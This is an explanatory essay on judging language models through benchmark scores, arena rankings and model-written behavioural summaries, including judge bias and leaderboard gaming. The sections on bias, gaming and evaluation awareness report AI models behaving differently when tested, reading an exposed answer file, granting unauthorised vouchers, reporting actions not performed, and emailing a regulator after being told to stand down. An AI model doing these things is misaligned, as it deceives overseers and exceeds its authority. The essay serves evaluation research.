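Small differences in prediction accuracy take many test prompts to detect. Distinguishing 78% accuracy from 76% at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 3,400 prompts per summary if each summary had its own set. If the reader predicts behaviour on the same prompts with each summary in turn, and switching summaries changes whether its prediction is correct on one prompt in ten, about 1,000 prompts would be enough.

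## What a summary adds to a benchmark score or an arena ranking

The argument for behavioural summaries is roughly that a score discards most of what a model's outputs show, whereas a summary keeps some of what matters, and a reader can act on it, for instance by choosing a different model or fixing a fault. Yang and colleagues argue similarly for report cards, which they offer as a supplement to benchmarks. There is a serious objection to each step of the argument.

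### What a score discards

InterCode is a set of beginners' hacking exercises in which an agent has to find a string of text hidden in a file system. In *Introducing Docent*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o five times on each of 79 tasks, and it succeeded in 68.6% of the 395 runs. That score doesn't show what happened in the 124 or so runs that failed. In ten cases the agent got stuck and began producing gibberish, including remarks about "chestnut facts". On a different benchmark, where the agent does customer service for an airline, Claude twice gave a customer a $100 voucher against company policy, once because the customer's wife had died. An airline would want to know about those vouchers regardless of the overall score.

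But finer-grained scores can also keep detail. Benchmarks usually ask each question in one wording, and *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) proposes using many equivalent wordings and reporting how successes are spread across questions. Suppose two models each score 60% on a benchmark. Model A answers six questions in ten correctly in every wording and the other four in none. Model B answers every question correctly in 60% of its wordings. If aᵢ is the share of wordings of question i that a model answers correctly, and each question is asked in three random wordings, the model's chance of at least one success is the average of 1 − (1 − aᵢ)³ across questions, and its chance of three successes is the average of aᵢ³.

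| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one random wording | 60% | 60% |
| Right on at least one of three | 60% | 94% |
| Right on all three | 60% | 22% |

Model B suits a patient user who can recognise a good answer and rephrase after a bad one. Model A is better for software that has to handle the same request reliably. A writer model given only one answer per question, as in a report card, couldn't have detected this difference.

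Splitting a score by subject can also show weaknesses that the overall score doesn't. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found a similar pattern in the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first on their benchmark of 206 professional tasks but was "bad" at software engineering. Someone choosing a coding assistant can use these results without a prose summary of the models.

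However, finer scores can only divide results into categories chosen in advance, and no benchmark had a category for chestnut facts. A model reading the transcripts can report such behaviour, although in this case the researchers helped by asking Docent whether the agent ever did anything irrelevant to the task. Report cards only narrowly outperformed a score-only baseline, which suggests that prose adds less for a skill people already know how to test.

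### Whether the writer keeps what matters

A summary also leaves out nearly everything, and the writer model selects what to keep. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives some idea of how well current models make such choices. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI and graded the results by hand against the standard expected of employees, which no model met on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of Epoch's index, but Astra averaged 65% on this work, 17 points below Fable.

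This is good evidence that a single benchmark score can hide a difference that matters to an employer. It is weaker evidence for the value of prose summaries, because the 17-point gap is a difference between two scores, and more realistic tasks and human graders were enough to reveal it. A summary might also have shown which parts of the work Astra did badly.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round in October in which each model had one attempt at each of 11 tasks. Going from zero to full marks on one task would therefore move a model's average by nine points. If the November round was about as small, a couple of unlucky attempts could account for much of the difference.

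Models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on writer models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from October. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do, although its own set-up had caused them.

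A model that writes behavioural summaries does nearly the same job, since it reads other models' outputs and interprets their failures. If it made this mistake, it might describe another model as unable to finish hard problems. A reader who checked the transcripts would find many unfinished problems and might well accept the claim.

Epoch's research tasks were more open-ended than summarising forty exam answers, so the comparison may be too harsh. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. That is a reason to give the writer narrow instructions, such as listing every run that ended without an answer and why it stopped, before asking for the most important findings. Asking the writer to review its own summary is less promising, because the models in Hong's study preferred their own output to better human work.

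### Acting on a description

A summary sentence such as "the agent keeps calling programs that aren't installed" suggests to a developer what to fix, while a score such as "GPT-4o solves 68.6% of the tasks" doesn't. The objection is that a reader can't tell how far to trust the summary.

Readers can calculate the uncertainty of the percentage. If all 395 InterCode runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4.6 points either side. Runs of the same task tend to have the same result, and if all five runs of each task always did, the interval would widen to about ten points either side. Readers can't calculate an interval for a summary's phrase "keeps calling" until someone counts how often the model does it.

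Counting how often each claim holds on new outputs solves part of the problem, but a summary can contain dozens of claims, and some false ones will pass by luck. At the usual 5% significance level, two out of 40 false claims would pass on average. Statisticians deal with this by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among those accepted. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies this method to descriptions of model behaviour. Its auditor model has to write each claim as a testable prediction that specifies the kind of query and the expected response.

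The best-known method of control, by Benjamini and Hochberg, starts from a p-value for each claim, which is the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong if the claim were false. The researcher puts the m p-values in order from the smallest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) q,

where q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate, and accepts the first k claims. Suppose five claims have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, and q is 5%. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so three claims survive. Testing each claim separately at 5% would have let through four.

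Summaries are harder to compare over time. If a model's March summary mentions carelessness with units and its September summary doesn't, the model may have improved, or the writer may have used the space for something else. The only safe way to find out is to test both versions for carelessness with units.

Scores have a milder form of this problem. Lee's index figures for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were 166 and 164, while Mantell and Stewart's were 169 and 166. Anyone who took one model's figure from each post would get the difference between them wrong, and might conclude that the models were tied. Many scores are also missing. *Evaluation Cards*, a project to standardise how developers and testers report results, gathered 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. That is under 3% of the possible pairings, so two models often won't have scores on the same benchmark. Anyone with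 access to both models can usually get the missing scores by running the benchmark.

### The three instruments compared

| | Benchmark score | Arena ranking | Behavioural summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Success on a fixed set of questions | How often voters prefer a model's answers | Patterns a writer model noticed in a set of outputs |
| Cost | Low per run for short questions, but good tests are expensive to build | Thousands of votes for each model | Moderate to write, high to check claim by claim |
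| Repeatability | High with the same questions and settings | Limited, since voters, prompts and rivals change | Low, since another run may pick different points |
| Statistical uncertainty | Easy to calculate | Usually published as an interval | Unknown unless someone tests the claims |
| Unexpected behaviour | Invisible unless it changes the marks | May change votes, but nobody learns why | Can be described, if the sample contains it and the writer notices |
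| Ranking models | Good for the skill tested | Good for general appeal | Poor without a further grading step |

The amount of work depends on how much precision the user wants. Estimating a win rate near 50% to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 votes. Checking a summary can take even more judgements, though models make them. VibeCheck uses two judges and shows them each pair of answers in both orders, so checking ten traits takes 40 judgements per pair, or 40,000 for a thousand pairs. Dunlap and colleagues kept this affordable by using cheap judge models, which they admit were often wrong.

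A summary can still contribute to a ranking if a grader compares the finished texts, and Card Elo tracked skill on particular topics better than general arena ratings did. But a user who only wants the ranking can get it from the marked answers at much lower cost. Benchmark scores and arena rankings are also less neutral than they look, because developers can tune a model to do well on them.

### Llama 3 in the arena

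Llama 3 70B ranked highly on Chatbot Arena in 2024 even though GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus both beat it on standard benchmarks such as MMLU. Dunlap and colleagues tried to explain this with traits VibeCheck had identified, such as Llama's humour, heavy formatting and infrequent moralising. Llama also used "I", "we" and "you" about three times as often as the other two models.

To find out whether these traits mattered to voters, the researchers fitted a logistic regression. It estimates the probability that a voter prefers answer A as

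P = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ν₁ + … + bₖνₖ)),

where each ν is the pair's VibeCheck score on one trait. A positive b means that voters tended to prefer the answer with more of that trait, when the other traits were equal. Humour and formatting had positive coefficients and ethical commentary a negative one, so voters tended to favour the traits that Llama had. Dunlap and colleagues believe that this explains some of Llama's high ranking.

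However, the traits did not predict individual votes very well. The table shows how accurately the traits VibeCheck found in one round, and GPT-4o's ready-made list of ten, predicted held-out votes.

| Prompts | VibeCheck, one round | Ready-made list |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Science, maths and coding | 56.0% | 58.4% |
| Writing and chat | 60.6% | 59.5% |

The full version of VibeCheck, with three rounds of discovery, reached 61% overall, the same as the ready-made list. According to the paper's introduction, VibeCheck predicts preferences better than the list, but the paper's own results don't support that. The three rounds did make VibeCheck better at recognising Llama's answers, so voters must have cared little about most of the extra traits it found.

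Llama won about half of its contests, so 60% is a modest improvement on guessing. On some other tasks, someone who knew which model wrote each answer could have beaten the traits by always picking the more popular model. On maths problems, the traits predicted 72.8% of preferences (of LLM judges this time), while always picking GPT-4o would have scored 76%. On news summaries, the figures were 61.4% and about 71%.

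Even an accurate prediction wouldn't show that jokes and bold type caused the votes. Dunlap and colleagues give the example of a model that seems more engaging because its answers are accurate and clear. Voters might prefer it for its accuracy, but the regression would attribute their votes to its engaging manner because it doesn't include a measure of correctness. A direct test would be to remove the jokes and formatting from some of Llama's answers, leave the content unchanged, and have people vote between the original and edited versions.

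The effect of a trait also depended on the task. Humorous responses were more likely to win on writing prompts but more likely to lose on science and coding prompts, where voters seemed to care most about logical rigour. A developer who read only that "users prefer Llama's humour" might add jokes to a coding assistant and make it less popular.

### Turning a description into an experiment

In the InterCode case, Docent helped Meng and colleagues notice that the agent was trying to use programs missing from its environment. One task required it to download a file, but the container had no internet access. The researchers installed 14 packages, mostly tools for inspecting files and breaking codes, and enabled the network. When they reran the same agent on the same tasks, its success rate rose from 68.6% to 78%, or about 37 more successful runs.

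In its short announcement, Transluce, the lab behind Docent, attributes the whole rise to the packages. But the full report also lists network access among the changes, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It does show that GPT-4o's original score partly measured the test environment. This matters because governments and labs may use this kind of benchmark to judge whether a model is dangerous.

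The agent still failed eleven tasks in all five runs, and a score would count them all as equally too hard for it. The researchers checked them by hand and found that four were broken. In one, the answer key had a formatting error, so it rejected the correct solution. Another required the agent to name the owner of an internet address, but the owner had changed since the task was written. For the other seven, the researchers gave the agent hints or corrected its code, and it then solved five. In one of these, it had read octal numbers as decimals, and it succeeded after they suggested considering other encodings. It failed the last two even with help.

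Reading transcripts can also lower a score. On Cybench, a harder set of hacking tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 12 of 40 tasks at least once. The researchers asked Docent for "unintended shortcuts" and found that in one task Claude had read the answer from a configuration file left exposed by mistake. With the answer removed, Claude failed all ten attempts. CAISI, a US government centre, has used AI tools of this kind to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

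None of this required Docent's descriptions to be reliable. Meng and colleagues warn that its summaries "often contain false positives", but testing a false lead wastes little more than a rerun. If the missing programs had made no difference, the success rate would have stayed near 68.6%, and the researchers would have had to look for another explanation. A reader who receives the summary without the rerun doesn't have this way to catch false positives.

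## Bias in the model that writes or grades the summary

Docent's false leads did little harm in the hacking exercises because a rerun soon exposed them. Errors in a consistent direction are more dangerous. If a writer model tends to overlook faults in models from its own developer, its summaries won't prompt readers to do the reruns that would reveal those faults.

### Bias in writing and bias in grading

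A writer model decides what to mention, how to word it and how serious it should sound. Suppose a subject model leaves the units out of six of its forty physics answers. One writer might ignore this, another might write "occasionally omits units", and a third "careless with units, so its results are unsafe to use". Both written comments are defensible readings of the record, but a reader would act on them differently. A grader's bias enters later, when it decides which of two summaries is better or whether a claim holds, and can lead it to fail a good summary or pass a bad one.

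| Bias | In a writer model | In a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | Describes its own outputs more kindly than equally good ones by other models | Favours summaries that it wrote or that describe it |
| Family favour | Is kinder to other models from its own developer | Favours summaries by or about those models |
| Position | Gives too much weight to the outputs it reads first | Prefers whichever summary comes first |
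| Length | Mistakes long answers for thorough ones | Mistakes a long summary for an informative one |
| Leniency | Plays down the faults of every subject | Accepts weak claims in every summary |
| Shared blind spot | Misses a fault that it has itself | Accepts a false claim because it would make the same mistake |

A model can miss faults it shares with the model it is summarising, even if it doesn't favour that model. This may be why VibeCheck, which used a GPT model to propose differences, failed to report that GPT-3.5 makes up facts.

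Researchers have mostly measured bias in scores and in choices between answers, which are easier to count than differences in wording. A model that gives higher scores to models from its own family would probably also describe them more favourably, but this is an inference from its scoring.

### Self-preference once quality is controlled

Epoch AI's researchers saw models prefer their own output to human work that the researchers knew was better. Usually nobody knows which work is better, so a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments that stand in for the answers' real quality.

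A subtler problem remains. A judge's wrong answers come from questions it finds hard, where it might vote for a wrong answer by anybody. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore calculated

d = s(own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer),

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer over the same better one. On MMLU questions, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 65.4%. But d was only 23.3 points, so it also voted for other models' wrong answers about 42% of the time. Over 37,448 comparisons, this control removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. On news summaries, the tested task most like grading a behavioural summary, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed none at all. Most of the judges in this study date from 2024 or earlier, however.

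Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested newer judges on checklists, which resemble claim-by-claim grading. They separated self-preference from leniency with a ratio:

ratio = O(own) / O(unrelated),

where O is the share of failed requirements that the judge wrongly marks as met. A judge that is equally lenient to everyone gets 1. With simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges scored above 1, but only two did so by a statistically significant margin. When the judges had to decide whether a program would pass a test, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. It still got 97% of all verdicts right, so this is a large multiple of what was probably a low error rate. Some of it may also be a shared blind spot, since a model that misreads a problem when writing the program may misread it again when grading.

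The same study included HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists written by people. GPT-5 rated itself about four points higher than a panel of judges did, and for some models self-preference shifted the score by up to ten points. Self-preference affected criteria about communication more than criteria about accuracy. This is a problem for summaries, which contain many sentences about a model's manner.

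### Names and recognition

Telling a judge who wrote a text can bias it even if the text itself doesn't. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale without knowing whose they were. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the other models' selections, but nearly every other judge rated them highly too. After controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and dropping two judges that gave almost everything the same marks, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.003 points.

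The judges then saw labels saying whose work they were scoring, some of them false. They gave a selection 0.43 points more when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model", regardless of who had made it. On research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by less, about 0.2 points out of ten, and lowered the score for feasibility.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a similar test on agent transcripts. Anthropic relies on Claude models to review such transcripts, and wanted to know whether they would be lenient towards other Claude models. A small Claude model produced all the transcripts, and in some of them it did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The researchers told graders in some cases that the transcript came from Claude and in others that it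 came from another leading model, and asked them to score how safe the behaviour was.

Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's, especially after a reminder that it was Claude itself. Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism in three of the four versions of the test. The difference in scores was under 0.2 points out of ten for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and under 0.1 and not statistically significant for an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The newest model showed the least favouritism, but Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differed despite belonging to the same generation, so capability may matter as much as age.

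These small differences are encouraging, but they don't rule out bias in summaries. In the story experiment, Claude Opus 4.7's ratings differed by about 0.3 points between the two labels, on a shorter scale, perhaps because originality is more a matter of opinion than safety is. Anthropic also avoided giving graders their own transcripts, so its test measures the effect of a name but not the effect of a model recognising its own style. A grader that isn't influenced by names can still approve of behaviour because it would have done the same. Anthropic acknowledges this risk in another test, in which Opus 4.6 scored how well Claude models followed the company's written principles.

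### Favour towards the same family

A model may favour answers from its own family even when it never judges its own answers. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judged answers from all four families, but no model judged its own. The natural measure of bias compares the share of contests a judge awards to its own family with the share it awards to the others, but here it mostly reflected the quality of the answers. It gave a bias of 16.0 points for Qwen, whose answers were the best, and none for Yi, whose answers were the worst.

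The researchers instead held the candidate fixed and changed the judge:

lift = P(f, f) − (1/3) Σ P(j, f),

where the sum covers the three judges from other families. The Yi judge awarded Yi 49.7% of its contests and the other judges awarded it 42.1%, which is a lift of 7.6 points. All four families had a positive lift, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The effect persisted after controls for answer length and for people's blind judgements of quality. It shrank by 61% when the researchers took into account how predictable each judge found the text, so familiar phrasing may explain much of it. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

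### Entangled roles in *Report Cards*

In the main experiments by Yang and colleagues, several models used to run the evaluation were also among those evaluated. Llama 3.1 405B did the matching and was one of the nine subjects. GPT-4o mini judged the cards for Card Elo and was one of the 17 models ranked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the cards, was apparently a subject as well, although the appendix leaves the exact version unclear.

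The writer's double role matters most where there is no answer key. The published card on Claude's response to proposed changes in its goals states that it "consistently demonstrates unwavering commitment to its ethical principles". A less sympathetic writer might have called the same refusals rigid. Card Elo can't settle this, because Yang and colleagues calculated it only for the MMLU topics and Chinese grammar. On MMLU, an overly kind card would raise Claude's card rating above what its answers deserved. That would slightly lower the overall agreement, but readers could easily miss the effect in a single figure for 17 models.

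The guesser may match familiar answers more easily. Of the 36 possible pairs of subjects, 21 include at least one Llama 3.1 model. If familiarity added five points of accuracy on those pairs, average accuracy would rise by 2.9 points, about as much as the cards' whole lead over the score-only baseline in physics. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published averages are not enough to rule it out.

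Researchers could check for bias in the guesser by reporting the Llama pairs separately and repeating the matching with a guesser from a family outside the nine. To test the writer, they could have models from several developers describe every subject, then compare how severe the cards on Claude sound when Claude wrote them and when others did. Awuni and colleagues made this comparison for judges. Researchers could also give a writer the same forty answers twice under different names and ask people which card is harsher.

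### How far model graders agree with people

Yang and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 70B rate card excerpts under almost the same instructions as their 18 volunteers. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the items in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.27 for relevance, 0.31 for informativeness and 0.04 for clarity. Showing the model examples of human ratings helped a little, and the best result was 0.40 for informativeness. For relevance and informativeness, the model's rating was typically about a point away from the volunteer's on a five-point scale. For clarity, the difference was only about half a point and people probably found most excerpts clear, so the low correlation is less concerning.

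Roles overlapped here too. GPT-4o wrote the cards for this part and was one of the three models they described.

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, studied text that, like a behavioural summary, interprets its source. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all the interpretations, and trained raters scored a sample of 60. The model rankings from Claude's scores and the raters' scores had a correlation of 0.60, which could easily be chance with only five models.

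In the individual disagreements, Claude tended to penalise sound inferences and reward statements that merely shared words with the transcript. One model interpreted "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" as a sign that the speaker was astonished. People gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but Claude gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker hadn't explicitly said so. Claude gave full marks to the claim that another speaker was describing "extensive experience as an educator", which people gave 2.22, when the remark was little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay". A grader with these habits would misjudge summaries of a subject's behaviour in the same way.

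Claude and the human raters did agree on which two models were weakest, so Han and colleagues recommend using judges like Claude to rule out weak candidates and leaving the final choice to people. The human ratings were also imperfect, with a reliability of about 0.5 for a single rater and 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three.

### What the remedies can fix

Using writer models from several developers makes favouritism easier to spot. If a Claude writer and a GPT writer describe the same transcripts, a fault that only one of them mentions is worth checking. Hiding the evaluated model's name is easy and should remove any bias the name causes, but a writer may still recognise the model, since current models can name the lab behind many texts from a single sample. Paraphrasing the outputs would hide some of the clues, but it would also remove much of the style the writer was supposed to describe.

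The standard remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare two summaries in both orders and combine the verdicts. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, 55.4% of verdicts changed when the order did. Random error alone would change at most 50%, because a judge that picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time gives two verdicts that disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Gemma's verdict changed on 78.8% of pairs, as it would if Gemma chose the first answer about 88% of the time regardless of content.

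Counting a pair as a tie when swapping the order reverses the verdict cancels the judge's preference for first place, but it also discards any other information in the verdict. The family lift was 21.1 points on pairs where the verdict stayed the same, compared with 6.7 overall. Those pairs are not a fair sample, but the gap suggests that swapping may partly hide family favouritism instead of removing it.

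A panel of graders helps when its members make different mistakes. Suppose five graders each overlook an invented quotation 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will overlook it in about 6% of cases. If all five overlook the same quotations, the majority will still be wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent such panels are. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to checking a claim against a record. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly

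n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ at 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18 independent votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone 71.8%. By the same measure, ten people were worth four to six votes.

Choosing judges from different developers didn't solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most similar errors, and a panel with one judge per family was worth only 1.93 votes. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few "errors" may have been reasonable readings, but the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes even on the easier sentences. A mixed panel can still reduce favouritism towards one family. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of judges from five families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate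 it.

Human spot checks are the best protection against errors that all the models share, provided people also check claims the models agree on. Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. At that rate, a person who checked 60 unanimous verdicts would almost certainly find a mistake. To find faults that every writer overlooked, the checker also has to read some of the original transcripts before seeing any summary.

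## Gaming: whether a summary can be made to flatter

A biased writer model may flatter a subject by accident, but a developer selling a model has a reason to seek a flattering summary deliberately. Gaming an evaluation means improving the result without improving what the evaluation is supposed to measure. Developers can game benchmarks and arena rankings, but there is an argument that prose is harder to game. The argument is that a developer can optimise a model only towards a fixed target, such as a percentage, and that a summary has none because nobody knows in advance what the writer will mention. A reader would also supposedly notice any tampering.

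People who act on summaries have to reduce them to something simpler. A company choosing between two chatbots must turn two pages of prose into one purchase, and a regulator must turn them into a yes or a no. Yang and colleagues did much the same when they turned their cards into Card Elo ratings. Summaries have no answer key to train a model on, and their writers are unpredictable, as VibeCheck's varying lists of traits show. But a developer who cared about Card Elo would have a number to raise and a known grader to tailor text to. Such text can sway a model grader's verdict.

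Models are already being ranked on behaviour that a summary would otherwise describe in words. In October 2026, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) introduced an Alignment Index based on real agent sessions. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the index measures failures such as unauthorised actions and "deceptive completion".

### Publishing the best of many attempts

Even without a fixed target, a developer can get a flattering result by making many attempts and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could do this on Chatbot Arena, where they could test several versions of a model anonymously and only the version they released received a public score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it launched Llama 4.

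The benefit depends on how much the scores vary. If the N versions have scores scattered around an average μ with standard deviation σ, and the scatter follows a normal curve, the expected best score is

E[max] = μ + c σ,

where c depends only on N. It is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.0 for 27. The scatter can come from real differences between the versions or from luck in the voting.

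Singh and colleagues entered the same model on the leaderboard twice under different names to see how much luck contributes to the scores. The two copies of Aya Vision 8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Cohere, which makes these models and competes on the leaderboard, employs several of the researchers.

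Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes the best of several scores is exploiting that noise. Arena's stronger objection was that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread in their simulations arbitrarily. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another about 50 points from testing twenty. By the formula above, those gains require standard deviations of about 65 and 27, so they can't come from the same assumptions. Arena estimates that 50 tests with 3,000 votes add only about 11 points, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

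New votes remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage a model has if it really does suit voters' tastes, as Meta's special arena version of Llama 4 Maverick did. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version for human preference.

Arena's policy as of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions in private and withdraw them. However, Arena now marks a score from pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the launch. If a model is listed early and the public version differs, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. These rules address lucky scores and swapped models, but a developer may still pick whichever version voters like best.

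Selection could work even better on summaries, because no new votes arrive to correct a lucky draft. Suppose a writer mentions a certain fault in 80% of its runs. If the runs are independent, a developer who makes ten attempts has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one summary that omits the fault, and every sentence in that summary could be true. With 27 attempts, the developer has a 75% chance of getting at least one summary that omits a fault the writer mentions 95% of the time.

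A developer could also choose the prompts. WildChat prompts hardly brought out the Gemma model's planted assumption about its user, so a developer could have hidden it by using those. Choosing a summary writer from the developer's own model family might bring some self-preference into the wording. If three of the card's twelve entries were still unfavourable, the developer could publish an excerpt with the other nine.

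### Training a model to please the writer

Changing the model takes more work, but it could affect summaries the developer doesn't control. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data with a fixed training budget. When they raised the share of arena data from 0% to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra arena data brought little benefit on other tasks.

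Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. The model judge makes the experiment more relevant to behavioural summaries, since a language model also reads the outputs to write those. The comparison isn't exact, because a judge only picks a winner, whereas a model writing a summary can describe an answer as warm and well organised but wrong.

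A developer may not know which writer model an outside evaluator will use. This makes gaming harder, but perhaps only slightly, because different models tend to make the same errors of judgement, as Kohli's panel did. A manner that impresses one writer model will probably impress several others.

### Whether a reader would notice

Readers might well notice exaggerated praise, but they can't tell from a summary alone that a fault has been left out. Outsiders could compare the arena version of Llama 4 with the public one, and Arena released more than 2,000 head-to-head results. Someone who has only the summary can't make that comparison.

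Yang, Dunlap, Kempf and their colleagues did not try to game their own summaries, and there may be no published experiment in which anyone has, so the claim that behavioural summaries are hard to game appears untested. A simple test would be to give a team a mediocre model and let the team choose the prompts, the writer and the excerpt, but forbid false statements. Researchers could then check whether people who read the team's summary made worse choices than people who read an ordinary one, and whether they suspected that the summary had been gamed.

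### Subject models that recognise a test

A record can also be flattering when nobody has tampered with it. Evaluation awareness, a subject model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how the model behaves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints (notes about the kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code in evaluations but not in deployment. A writer that read only the evaluation transcripts would truthfully report that the model uses type hints, but users would get code without them.

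That model was built to behave differently when tested. In ordinary models the effects vary in size and direction, and what a model learned in training about evaluations may make it behave more safely even if it never mentions a test. The transcript then contains no remark for the summary writer to report.

In Petri 2.0, Anthropic used two methods to make the staged conversations harder to recognise as tests. A classifier checks each of the auditor's messages before the subject sees it, and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. The developers also rewrote the scenarios, adding specific names and places and making the opportunities for bad behaviour subtler. They couldn't remove every clue, because a scenario about misusing sensitive information, for example, has to give the subject that information, even if doing so looks suspicious.

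On Claude models, the two changes together reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the new scenarios alone. These are relative reductions, so a model that voiced suspicion in 20 of 100 conversations would still do so in about 11 with both changes. Anthropic measured only suspicions the subject stated and had no concrete evidence about unstated ones.

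Most subjects misbehaved about as often as before, but several took less drastic action on their own initiative. The developers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed or ignored the subtler opportunities to misbehave. A writer could easily describe a model as restrained when it had only failed to notice the opportunity.

A later measure tries to catch unspoken awareness too. Researchers show the subject model an audit transcript and a real one, and ask which is more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the standard Petri audit only 10% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 only 2%. When they had the auditor draft several versions of each message and revise them using the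 subject model's criticism, the figures rose to 26% and 7%, so both models could still usually spot the audit when asked to compare.

Both Claude models and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed more concerning behaviour in the more realistic audits, while GPT-5.5 showed less. In the standard audits, GPT-5.5 had sometimes taken drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, usually after it was bluntly ordered to stand down and couldn't reach a human. The realistic audits didn't put it in that position, and it raised its concerns through the normal channels. Opus 4.8 reported actions it hadn't performed more often in the realistic audits, because their longer workflows gave it more opportunities to do so. Two writers could therefore describe the same model quite differently, depending on how realistic its audit was.

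Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The share of comparisons in which the audit passed as the real transcript rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which subjects cheated on their tasks didn't change significantly. Ahlqvist and colleagues also think that current models rarely game evaluations. Even so, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model voiced suspicion of being tested too often for the results to be reliable. A writer summarising the same transcripts should at least report how many contain such remarks.

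### Final reports that overstate the work

Coding agents usually finish a job with a message to the user about what they did. A model summarising hundreds of long runs may rely on these messages, especially if it receives only the end of each transcript.

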